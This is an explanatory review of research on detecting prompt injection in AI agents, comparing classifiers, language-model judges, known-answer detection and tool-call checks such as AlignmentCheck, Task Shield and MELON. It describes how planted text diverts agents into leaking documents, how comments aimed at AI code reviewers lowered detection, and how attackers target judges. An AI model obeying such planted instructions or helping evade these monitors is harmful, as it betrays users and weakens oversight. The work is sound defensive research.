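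Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the larger Prompt Guard 2 classifier on public recordings of ten language models working as agents in AgentDojo. They ran the classifier over the messages from users and tools, and counted a successful attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it. The attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 47.0%. In a separate comparison, Meta set each detector's threshold so that false alarms reduced task completion by 3%. At that setting, the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks, and ProtectAI's model prevented 22.2%.

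However, the recordings all used one attack template, and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that the classifier may not be enough against more varied attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this warning with an independent test of a Prompt Guard classifier placed in front of an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The test used five static attacks from AgentDojo and other sources. The classifier reduced the success rate of a plain override of earlier instructions from 25.2% to zero, but reduced that of an attack tailored to the agent's tools only from 41.9% to 31.2%.

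The classifier also reduced the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task, from 44.5% to 25.5% averaged over the five attacks. As He and colleagues point out, detectors of this kind discard the whole tool output when they flag it, including the parts the user needs.

### Why a classifier can learn trigger words

Training rewards correct scores regardless of how the model reaches them. Suppose the word "ignore" appears in 400 of 1,000 injected training texts and in 4 of 1,000 harmless ones. A model that flags every text that contains the word would be right about 99% of those texts. Working out what a sentence asks for, and from whom, is harder and would add little accuracy on those texts. Researchers call an easy but unreliable cue like this word a shortcut.

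Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found that the classifier ProtectAI v2 flagged a programmer's question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning, and that its attention weights were concentrated on the word "ignore". Attention weights are only suggestive evidence of why a model made a decision, so Li and Liu also built a behavioural test called NotInject, a set of harmless texts that they constructed in three steps.

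1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of harmless texts and in a collection of attacks, and calculated the difference between the two ranks. A word that ranks 2,000th in harmless text and 50th in attacks has a difference of 1,950, which makes it a candidate trigger word.
2. GPT-4o-mini and then three reviewers with security expertise removed candidates that had no particular connection with attacks.
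3. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words. There are 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, for a total of 339. The researchers checked them by hand.

Li and Liu tested four open classifiers, including ProtectAI v2 and the first Prompt Guard, on the NotInject sentences, all of which are harmless. Each classifier wrongly flagged more than 40% of them. Prompt-shield's hand-written rules flagged 3 of the same 339 sentences. A rule usually requires a whole phrase, while these classifiers seem to react to single words. A trained detector can therefore make cruder distinctions than a list of rules, even though it can represent meaning.

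Li and Liu's remedy was PIGuard, which they first released as InjecGuard. They trained a DeBERTa classifier on 61,089 harmless and 15,666 injected texts. These included 435 texts generated by GPT-4o-mini to cover formats such as emails, tables and log files, which were underrepresented in the open collections. They then fed the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an injection, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate 1,000 harmless texts that combined the flagged tokens, and added these texts to the training data.

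PIGuard averaged over 83% accuracy across ordinary harmless texts, attacks and NotInject, compared with about 64% for the next-best open classifier. But its NotInject result probably overstates its accuracy, because it was trained on corrective texts in the same format as the test sentences. GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets, using one, two or three suspicious words in each text.

Some newer safety models do much better on NotInject, but their false-positive rates still rise with the number of trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite's rate rises from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's from zero to 3.5%. However, these are general safety models, and their results on harmless sentences do not show how well they detect injections.

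A classifier that relies on trigger words can also miss reworded requests, as a pattern filter does. PIGuard's corrective texts teach the model that a suspicious word can be harmless, but they do not directly address this problem because they include no injections without suspicious words.

### Holding out whole datasets

A classifier can also learn to recognise where its training texts came from. Developers typically combine many public datasets, some of which contain only attacks and others only harmless text. If every email from the Enron archive of business messages is harmless, for instance, a classifier can label them all correctly by recognising their format. It will also do well on a standard test, in which some texts from each dataset are used for training and the rest for testing.

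Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates results, using 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the AUC was 0.996 in the standard test and 0.912 on the held-out datasets. The gap for three other models ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

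Some datasets had much larger gaps than this average. For the Enron emails, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6% when the training data contained none of them. All of these emails are harmless, so the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% at the same threshold. The two rates come from different samples of the archive, but the difference is far too large for sampling to explain. A detector with a 17.4% false-positive rate would be close to unusable for an agent that reads office email. Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points for another dataset and by about 1 for a third.

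Detection was just as uneven. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection it had not trained on, while a probe on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Both had an AUC above 0.99 in the standard test, so their scores there did not predict the difference.

The cause of the gap is less clear. Fomin found that a second classifier could identify which dataset a text came from with 89% accuracy, using the same activations, so the information needed for a shortcut was available. But removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features took their place. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap. Fomin therefore does not claim to have shown that shortcuts cause it.

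Fomin did not retrain PIGuard or Prompt Guard 2 in this way, so the size of the gap for them is unknown. The risk applies to them too, since PIGuard's training data also combines harmless collections with separate collections of attacks. Fomin also ran several released detectors on the full set of texts. ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless texts, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% and wrongly flagged 0.4%. Deepset's classifier caught 99.8% of all attacks but wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

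### Does training on more rewordings help?

One response to rewording is to train the classifier on more of it. If the training data contains the same request in a hundred wordings, no single phrase predicts the label, so the model is more likely to learn what the versions share. However, all hundred may use the same strategy for diverting the agent, such as presenting the request as part of the user's task. The model could then learn to detect that strategy well but still miss injections that use others.

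He and colleagues tested this on agents with two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it whenever the target agent carries out the attacker's task. They ran both against Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDyn, a set of multi-step agent tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

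The researchers then retrained one copy of the agent on each collection and tested both copies on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks that were not used in training. One attack was static, and the other two revised each injection over up to 250 attempts. After retraining by reinforcement learning, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection had a worst-case attack success rate (the highest across the three attacks) of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

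He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with supervised training, in which the agent learns to copy correct actions. They also tested PIPETTE, their own attack tool.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks collected on Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Worst case, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Worst case, supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
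| Successful attacks collected on Llama 3.1 8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Worst case, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Worst case, supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection led to a weaker agent than RL-Hammer's in three of the four settings, but the differences are small. The largest is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, which is borderline by the usual statistical standards. The other three settings differ by only one or two tasks, and with 40 task pairs, each pair counts for 2.5 percentage points. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore do not estimate how often an attacker would succeed in ordinary use.

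The supervised training that produced these low rates also reduced the share of attack-free tasks that Qwen3-4B completed, from 61.9% to 49.5% on RL-Hammer's collection. This drop may partly explain the low rates, because an agent that abandons more tasks gives an attacker fewer opportunities.

He and colleagues think the larger collection helped less because PISmith kept reusing a few strategies. Both older tools are designed to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could score well on such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To measure strategies instead, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack diverted the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring strategies. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how fully those strategies explained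 a set of unseen attacks. For Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving early in the run.

PIPETTE uses the same kind of grade to guide its search for attacks, by adding a further reward:

extra reward = success × (1 − coverage)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and coverage is a score for how well the strategies found so far explain the attack. A new wording of a familiar strategy has coverage near 1, so it receives almost no extra credit. PIPETTE's collection reached a coverage of about 0.6 on the unseen attacks and produced the most robust agent in all four settings.

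It was also the largest collection, so the experiment does not show that collecting more attacks is harmful. It suggests that extra attacks help when they add new strategies. He and colleagues acknowledge that the collections also differ in size and in how the tools sampled them, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

The study retrained agents but no detectors, so its percentages cannot predict how a retrained classifier would perform. The explanation probably still applies, because a classifier also learns from its examples, and it learns little about one strategy from a thousand wordings of another. Liu's audit of PIGuard's training data supports this. When attacks appeared in an unfamiliar kind of tool output, PIGuard was no better at finding those it had trained on than new ones. A developer with a limited budget should therefore expect to gain more from adding new strategies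 and new kinds of surrounding text than from adding more wordings of known attacks.

A wider range of strategies may cause a problem for a classifier but not for an agent. Some of the attacks that He and colleagues collected look like ordinary workflow notes, such as an item on a to-do list. An agent can learn to disregard a note about forwarding a report because it can compare the note with the user's request. A classifier that reads only the tool output cannot make that comparison, so to catch these attacks it would have to flag genuine notes too. Meta had this problem with the first Prompt Guard and responded by narrowing what the classifier looks for.

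## Language models as judges of untrusted text

An LLM judge can compare untrusted text, such as a calendar event record, with the user's request, which most classifiers don't receive. The defender writes a question in ordinary language, adds both texts, and sends the prompt to a general language model. The model doesn't need training on labelled injections, and the defender can change what counts as an injection by editing the question.

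### From a question to a score

Liu built two such judges from small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the meeting example, Liu's method would work as follows.

1. The program writes a prompt that contains the user's request, the event record, and a question: does the record try to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for?
2. The model reads the prompt and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the first token of its answer.
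3. The program adds up the probabilities of the different ways to write "yes", does the same for "no", and ignores all other tokens. The score is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).
4. The program flags the record if the score exceeds the threshold.

Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.06, "No" 0.20 and "no" 0.02, with the remaining 0.12 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.66 / 0.88 = 0.75, so the program flags the record at a threshold of 0.5.

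This method needs access to the token probabilities. Another option is to ask the model to write down a number. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for the probability that a text was an attack, a decision, and a short reason. They then corrected the stated probabilities with a standard formula:

*p*′ = σ(*z* / *T*)

Here *z* is the log-odds of the stated probability, σ turns log-odds back into a probability, and *T* is a constant fitted on separate examples. The fitted value was 1.591, which turns a stated 90% into about 80%. The correction makes the probabilities less extreme but keeps their order, so it cannot help the judge tell attacks from harmless text. It improved one measure of the probabilities' accuracy and slightly worsened two others.

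The threshold matters as much for a judge as for a classifier. Lan and colleagues also chose a threshold of about 5% to prioritize catching attacks. At that threshold, the judge caught every attack in a set of 1,000 calibration texts but flagged 98.6% of the harmless ones.

### Gains over a classifier, and the price

The same study gives a rough measure of how much reading for meaning helps a judge. Lan and colleagues ran the GPT-5.5 judge and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on 47,611 texts from four collections. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge missed 17.1% of attacks and flagged 13.0% of harmless texts. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 93.2% and flagged 10.0%.

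Part of that gap arises because Prompt Guard 2 looks only for explicit attempts to override instructions, while 86% of the attacks came from BIPIA. The judge also achieved its result with false alarms on 13% of harmless texts, which few deployments could tolerate. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 8.4% of the attacks.

The other expected gain comes from showing the judge the user's request. Liu's two judges saw it and caught 54–78% of injections in agents' tool outputs at a 1% false-positive rate, fewer than the best specialised classifiers did. Knowing the request therefore does not make up for everything a classifier learns from suitable training data. But a small classifier may not be able to use the request at all. When Liu passed it to Sheltron, the false-positive rate on AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs rose from 10.6% to 26.0%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe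 this use, so the model had probably never learned to handle the extra text.

A judge's results also depend on the question it is given. Liu's question was about actions, and the prompt told the judge not to flag ordinary requests between people. On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught 69% of one group of code attacks but only 1% of the attacks that changed how the model answered the user, for example by reversing the text of the answer. A question that also covered changes to the answer might have caught more of these attacks and raised more false alarms. Liu tried only one question, so the size of either effect is unknown.

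Judges are slower than classifiers. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the classifier Prompt Guard 2 took 31 milliseconds to process a short document on an Apple M4 Max chip, while a single pass through a model with eight billion parameters took 139 milliseconds. A judge that writes out an answer takes longer because each new token requires another pass. Lan and colleagues' judge took 3.9 seconds on average, including network delays, compared with 44 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 2 on local hardware.

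To save time, a system can run the classifier on every text and send only the uncertain cases to the judge. Lan and colleagues tested this arrangement with the judge at its strict 5% threshold. With the larger Prompt Guard 2 model as the classifier, the system had to send about 92% of all texts to the judge to miss no more than 1% of attacks, and it then wrongly blocked 41% of the harmless texts. The classifier was rarely uncertain about the attacks it missed. On average, it gave them a 1.1% probability of being attacks, so most of them would not reach the judge if only uncertain cases were sent.

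### PromptArmor

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the judge to remove only the injected part of a tool output, rather than discard the whole output because of one injected request. The system has three stages.

1. A general language model, which they call the guardrail model, reads the tool output and decides whether it contains an injection.
2. If it does, the model copies out the injected text.
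3. Ordinary program code finds that text in the original and deletes it, and the agent receives the rest.

Models often change spaces or punctuation when they copy text, so the code in the third stage searches for the copied words in the same order and allows any characters between them. The search still fails if the model substitutes a word. The model may also copy only part of a request. If it copied the sentence asking for the budget document but left out a later line with the outside address, the agent would still read that line.

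Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent and four published attack templates. The table gives their false-positive and bypass rates, averaged over the templates. For the attack success rate, they counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any template achieved it.

| Defence | False-positive rate | Bypass rate | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
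|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% | 68.7% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0% | 72.0% |
| PromptArmor, o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% | 76.4% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |

With the three newer models, the agent completed more of the users' tasks than with no defence, because it could continue from the cleaned text. ProtectAI's classifier cut the share of completed tasks by more than half.

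GPT-3.5 did worse partly because it lacked a definition of "prompt injection". When Shi and colleagues added one to its prompt, the bypass rate fell from 60.2% to 15.7%, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.06% to 11.2%. They also tried three sizes of the open model Qwen3. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 62.6% of harmless outputs when it answered directly and missed 75.7% of injected ones when it reasoned first. Reasoning helped the 8-billion-parameter version, reducing its bypass rate from 26.6% to 15.8%. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors with or without reasoning.

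These results would be less reliable if the models had seen AgentDojo during training. To check, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the beginnings of AgentDojo texts and compared its continuations with the real ones. Only 3.5% of the continuations were similar enough to suggest memorisation.

A bigger limitation is that the four templates are well known and barely disguised as ordinary text, so results on them are weak evidence of how PromptArmor would handle a request that an outsider has reworded to resemble a note between colleagues. Shi and colleagues did use a search tool to generate new templates. PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 missed 4.9% of attacks when the templates were developed against an undefended agent and 2.3% when they were developed against PromptArmor itself, and almost none of these attacks succeeded.

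Other researchers' results for PromptArmor vary widely. On AgentDojo, Wang and colleagues found more missed attacks and false alarms than Shi and colleagues had with the newer models. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, ranks PromptArmor with GPT-4o as one of the two best text detectors it covers, with consistently few false alarms. But *PIShield* (2025), which introduces a rival detector, reports an average bypass rate of 45.9% for PromptArmor at a 1.3% false-positive rate. The bypass rate ranged from 12% on one attack collection to 93% on another.

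The attacks in the *PIShield* test may explain some of the difference. The test counts any instruction planted in the data as an injection, and many of these instructions are harmless exercises from a training set. A model screening for malice could reasonably let them through. But an agent that followed one would still be doing something the user had not requested, so a defender could not ignore these misses.

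### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection uses a language model without asking for its opinion of the text. The program draws a random string, such as seven letters, and tells a model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows. It then appends the tool output. If the model repeats the string, the program treats the text as harmless. If the string is missing from the answer, the program concludes that something in the text diverted the model. Writing *k* for the secret string, *r* for the instruction to repeat it, *x* for the tool output and *g* for the detection model, the rule is:

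flag *x* if *k* does not appear in *g*(*r* + *x*)

In the meeting example, the model should repeat the string after reading an ordinary event record. After reading the outsider's version, it might instead reply that it has no access to the budget document. The program would then flag the record because the string is missing.

In principle, this test is well suited to detecting reworded injections, because it depends on how a text affects a model and not on the phrases it contains. But the detection model, unlike the agent, has no tools, no user and no request to move a meeting. A remark that one guest still lacks the budget document might lead a helpful agent to send the document, yet not distract a model whose only job is to repeat seven letters.

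An ordinary language model is also mediocre at known-answer detection. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *DataSentinel* that the method raised false alarms on up to 10% of harmless texts for some tasks and missed up to 21% of machine-optimised attacks. They address this by training the detection model to be easier to divert, so that it fails to repeat the secret string whenever an injection is present.

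### DataSentinel's training objective

DataSentinel's training imitates a contest between a defender and an attacker who knows about the detector. The attacker looks for an injected text *x*′ that leaves the detection model *g* repeating the secret but still gets the application's own model *f* to produce the attacker's chosen output *y*. The defender then adjusts *g* to catch that text. With *u* as the application's task instruction, the objective is:

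min over *g* of { mean [ max over *x*′ of ( −ℓ(*k*, *g*(*r* + *x*′)) − α ℓ(*y*, *f*(*u* + *x*′)) ) ] + β mean [ ℓ(*k*, *g*(*r* + *x*)) ] }

The loss ℓ is small when a model's output is close to the stated target and large when it is far away. The formula has three parts:

- The first loss measures how far the detection model is from repeating the secret after an injected text. The attacker wants this loss to be small, and the defender wants it to be large.
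- The second loss measures how far the application's model is from doing what the attacker wants. It keeps the simulated attacker from choosing text that evades the detector but has no effect on the application. The constant α sets its weight.
- The third loss applies to harmless text *x*, after which the detection model should still repeat the secret. The constant β sets how much the defender cares about false alarms.

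Nobody can solve this problem exactly, so in each round Liu and colleagues improve the attacks against the current detector, then retrain the detector on the improved attacks and on harmless text. To save computation, they optimise one linking passage shared by all the injected texts in a round, instead of optimising each text separately.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 35,700 injected texts, made with nine existing attacks, for tasks such as summarising and spam detection. The false-positive rate was close to zero, and the bypass rate was at most 7%. They acknowledge that DataSentinel works less well when the attacker's task is the same as the user's. The outsider's suggestion to move the meeting to 6 a.m. is such a case, since a proposed time is unlikely to stop the detection model from repeating the secret.

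DataSentinel has been less reliable in other researchers' tests. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues measured a bypass rate of 48.8% at a 0.1% false-positive rate, close to Wang and colleagues' result. In the *PIShield* test, DataSentinel missed only 10.4% of attacks, but it flagged every harmless text in two collections of long documents, compared with at most 1% in four collections of short ones. A model trained to be easily diverted may fail to repeat the secret after several pages of any text. *WAInjectBench*, however, ranks DataSentinel and PromptArmor as the two best text detectors for web agents.

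*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) also describes a structural weakness in the approach. The verdict depends on the output of a model that is meant to follow instructions in the untrusted text, so an attacker can use those instructions to influence the verdict. In the paper's tests, DataSentinel's detection rate fell as low as 1.5%.

### The judge reads the same hostile text

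A more general objection is that every judge in this section is a language model whose prompt mixes the defender's question with untrusted text, so it can mistake data for instructions, just as the agent can. An attacker who suspects that a judge is present can write text that targets both models. The text has to make the agent take a particular action, but it only has to make the judge answer "no" to the defender's question.

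Research on language models that judge in other roles, such as grading answers, ranking search results and choosing tools, supports the objection. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes a machine-optimised attack that evaded three existing detection methods at rates between 40% and 100%. It also describes judges that gave high marks to superficial inputs with no real reasoning. These judges were assessing quality, not looking for injections, so the rates do not apply to injection detectors, but the models read untrusted text in the same way.

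Cloudflare, which runs small programs called Workers for its customers, has studied a closer case. In March 2026, its researchers found a script full of comments assuring any AI that might inspect it that the code was safe. Comments have no effect when a program runs, so these could only have been meant for an automated reviewer. For *Adversarial deception* (2026), the researchers added varying amounts of reassuring comments to 100 scripts they had already confirmed to be malicious or abusive, then asked seven language models to judge the scripts in a total of 18,400 calls.

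The models detected an average of 67.3% of the scripts without added comments, and 53.3% in the condition where the comments helped the attacker most. In some other conditions, the comments made the models more likely to flag the scripts.

The 14-point drop may overstate the effect of the comments. Cloudflare grouped the results by the share of each file that the comments took up, so the groups probably also differ in file size. The models did much worse on large files even without comments. Since every script was malicious, the study could not measure a false-positive rate. Still, it shows that text in the material under review can shift a judge's verdict without explicitly ordering it to change its answer.

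### Protecting the judge

One reply to the objection is that the judge does a different job from the agent, even when both use the same model. The judge has to assess the text, whereas the agent has a task to which the text may seem relevant. The clearest evidence comes from PromptArmor, where at least one of four attack templates hijacked GPT-4.1 as an agent in 54.5% of cases, but GPT-4.1 as a judge missed only 0.13% of the injected texts. Using a different model as the judge made no clear difference, as GPT-4o and o4-mini missed slightly more than GPT-4.1 did. However, the templates were written to attack agents, so the result shows that a text that hijacks an agent does not automatically fool a judge built on the same model, but not that fooling both is hard for an attacker who tries.

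A defender can also restrict the judge's output. In Liu's design, the program reads only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and the judge has no tools, so hostile text cannot make it send an email or leak a file. The design also avoids a problem Cloudflare observed, where some models returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. An attacker who can cause that failure gets through if the program treats a missing verdict as safe, or halts the user's task if the program treats it as an alarm. Restricting the output limits the damage a fooled judge can do, but it does not necessarily make the judge harder to fool, because the answer the attacker wants, "no", is still permitted. Liu did not test the judges against attackers who target them.

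Better instructions may also help. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tests a hardened prompt called InjectDefuser for models that judge whether web pages are phishing sites, when those pages may contain injections. Stronger models kept a low false-positive rate on legitimate sites with this prompt, though the number of added false alarms depended on how well the model could tell planted instructions from harmless oddities. With GPT-5, the prompt added at least 573 tokens, or about $0.0007, to each check. That cost is small for a single page, but it would recur for every tool output an agent receives.

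Cloudflare recommends removing comments from code before a model reviews it. This works because the program runs the same way without them. A defender cannot safely delete any equivalent part of an email or an event description, because the useful information is in the same kind of prose as the injection.

The remaining option is to train a model for the task. DataSentinel does this, but its detection model still has to generate an answer after reading the untrusted text. *PIShield* avoids this step by running the text through Llama 3.1 8B once and giving the model's internal state at the last token to a simple classifier, trained on 10,000 clean and 10,000 injected texts. *PIShield* reports an average bypass rate of 1.4% at a 0.5% false-positive rate, and takes 0.03 seconds per text, compared with about one second for PromptArmor. It missed at most 2% of attacks that used machine-optimised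 strings to target both the detector and the application's model.

These strings were not fluent rewordings, and the figures come from the tool's own developers. PIShield also lacks the main advantage of a judge, which is the use of the user's request. It looks for any instruction in the data, and its developers accept that it may flag legitimate ones.

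## Checking the proposed tool call instead of the wording

A detector can also skip the event record and check the tool call the agent proposes after reading it. The outsider can word the request for the budget document in thousands of ways, but the document only leaves the company if the agent shares it, emails it or otherwise sends it out. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, count just 74 tools across AgentDojo's four environments. A detector that judges the proposed call should therefore be less sensitive to rewording than one that judges text.

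*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the attacker controls the tool output but cannot change the user's request. If a check compares the proposed tool call with the request, the attacker can't change one of its inputs, and the other, the call, stays the same however the attacker words the injection.

This reasoning holds only if the harm requires a tool call, the harmful call looks different from the calls the task needs, and the attacker's text doesn't influence the checker. There are also more possible actions than tools, because a call includes arguments, such as a recipient or a file name.

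### One proposed call, step by step

In the meeting example, the check would work as follows.

1. The program stores the user's request separately from anything the agent reads later.
2. After reading the event record, the agent proposes to share the budget document with the outside address, and the program holds the call.
3. The checker receives the user's request, the history of the task and the proposed call. Sharing the document does not help to move the meeting, so the program blocks the call.
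4. The agent proposes to change the event's time to 9 a.m. on Friday. The checker approves, and the program makes the change.

The checker also has to approve intermediate steps, such as looking up whether the guests are free on Friday. It is harder to decide how much history the checker needs. Suppose the record says that any change needs the room owner's permission, and the agent proposes an email to the owner. The checker may block the email if it hasn't seen the record. But the record also includes the outsider's request, so a checker that reads it faces the same risk as a judge of incoming text.

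### Asking whether the call serves the request

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, is a general language model prompted with a few examples to compare an agent's reasoning and actions with the user's objective. It considers the whole sequence of actions, and if the agent's goal appears to have changed, LlamaFirewall halts the agent. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck with only the agent's own messages and tool calls. This limits its exposure to hostile text, although the agent can repeat that text in its reasoning.

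On the AgentDojo recordings also used to test Prompt Guard 2, AlignmentCheck reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, while Prompt Guard 2 reduced it to 7.5%. With AlignmentCheck, the share of completed tasks fell from 47.7% to 43.1%. Using both defences reduced the attack success rate to 1.75% and task completion to 42.7%. On Meta's own test of hijacked agents, AlignmentCheck detected over 80% of attacks with a false-positive rate below 4%.

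Testing on recordings may make AlignmentCheck look better than it is. An attack counted as stopped if AlignmentCheck flagged the recording at any point, even after the harmful call. In real use, flagging a harmful email after the agent has sent it would be too late to stop the attack.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, define the comparison more precisely. Their system, also called Task Shield, uses a language model to extract the tasks *t* from the user's request. For each proposed call *e*, the model gives a score *c*(*e*, *t*) between 0 and 1 for how much the call contributes to each task, taking the history into account. The program adds up the scores:

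*C*(*e*) = Σₜ *c*(*e*, *t*)

The detector treats a tool call as misaligned if its scores across the user's tasks total zero. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to share a project budget with stakeholders, and the agent searches recent files for it. The search may not find the budget, but it is a reasonable attempt, so it gets a medium score. If the user only wanted to move a meeting, sharing the budget should score zero. The threshold is lenient because one small positive score for any of the user's tasks is enough to approve a call.

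Task Shield applies the same test to instructions in tool outputs and to the agent's written messages. When a tool call fails the test, the program blocks it, reminds the agent of the user's tasks and lets it try again. Task Shield's published design checks each call before the program runs it, although a paper by He and colleagues describes it as a prompt-level defence that never checks the next action.

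With GPT-4o as both agent and checker, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest of three AgentDojo attacks from 47.7% to 2.1%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 73.2% of 97 tasks with Task Shield, up from 69.1% without it. The difference is four tasks, each run once, so it may be due to chance.

### Running the agent without the request

As Ji and colleagues describe it, MELON instead compares the agent's tool calls with those of a second copy, which receives the same tool outputs but a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. If both copies propose similar calls, MELON flags a possible injection, because the tool output alone was enough to cause the call.

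In the meeting example, both copies might propose sharing the budget document, because the event description contains an instruction to share it. Only the first copy would propose moving the meeting, because the second isn't given the request to move it. No model has to judge whether the event description looks suspicious or whether the call is justified.

This design can miss an attack or raise a false alarm. It can miss an injection that influences the agent only in combination with the user's request, because the second copy then does nothing and the program finds no match. It can raise a false alarm when a harmless tool output prompts the same call from both copies, such as a lookup that any agent would make after reading it. MELON does well on fixed attacks but much less well against attackers who adapt to it.

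### Training the agent to check its own actions

RETA, the method that He and colleagues propose, builds the check into the agent. They train the agent to write out its reasoning before each action, and another model grades that reasoning on two conditions:

- It explicitly identifies anything in the latest tool output that tries to divert the agent from the user's task.
- The planned tool calls follow from the user's task alone and do not depend on instructions in any tool output.

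The agent also earns rewards for completing the user's task and for not completing the attacker's, and these rewards count for more than the grade. The training attacks come from a search that rewards new strategies, much like PIPETTE's search.

A smaller experiment gives the best evidence that the reasoning itself helps. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B to copy safe responses to attacks, with and without the reasoning. Including the reasoning reduced the average success rate of five unseen static attacks from 19.6% to 4.2% and raised the share of attack-free tasks completed from 49.5% to 54.6%.

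| | Qwen3-4B, no defence | Qwen3-4B, RETA | Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | Llama 3.1 8B, RETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, static attacks | 33.3% | 2.9% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Attack success rate, adaptive attacks | 32.1% | 2.9% | 14.2% | 3.8% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 61.9% | 60.8% | 48.5% | 45.4% |

The adaptive rates come from only 40 vulnerable task pairs per model, and both models are small. On Qwen3-4B, tasks took 2.1 to 2.7 times as long with RETA, depending on the environment. The method also requires retraining the agent, which most users of commercial models can't do.

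RETA has no separate program that can block a call. In some of the remaining failures, the agent identified the attacker's request as untrusted and then carried it out anyway. In others, it treated ordinary data as unsafe and abandoned the user's task. In the meeting example, an agent that made this mistake might refuse to use the event record, including the details it needs to find the meeting.

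### Results and costs on GPT-4o

Ji and colleagues tested nine defences, including AlignmentCheck, Task Shield and MELON, on GPT-4o. They used the AgentDojo benchmark and the larger Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has 420 tools. The table gives false-positive rates as ranges across AgentDojo's four environments and costs as multiples of the undefended agent's.

| | No defence | AlignmentCheck | Task Shield | MELON |
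|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, AgentDojo | 15.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Attack success rate, ASB | 31.0% | 13.8% | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 80.4% | 77.3% | 83.5% | 72.1% |
| False-positive rate | – | 0–15% | 12.5–75% | 0–15% |
| Tokens used | 1× | 2.0× | 62.5× | 6.7× |
| Time taken | 1× | 2.8× | 3.5× | 2.8× |

Task Shield raises by far the most false alarms, but they do not appear to reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. Ji and colleagues attribute this to its feedback, which lets the agent continue after an alarm. The false-positive rate is therefore a poor measure of disruption unless the defence responds to an alarm by stopping the task or discarding something the agent needs.

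Two of the results for Task Shield warrant caution. Its success rates for three of the four AgentDojo attacks, and those for undefended GPT-4o, match to two decimal places the rates that Jia and colleagues had already published, so they are probably not an independent replication. The token count is also suspicious, because Task Shield reportedly used 238 times as many tokens as the undefended agent in the banking environment but took only 1.6 times as long.

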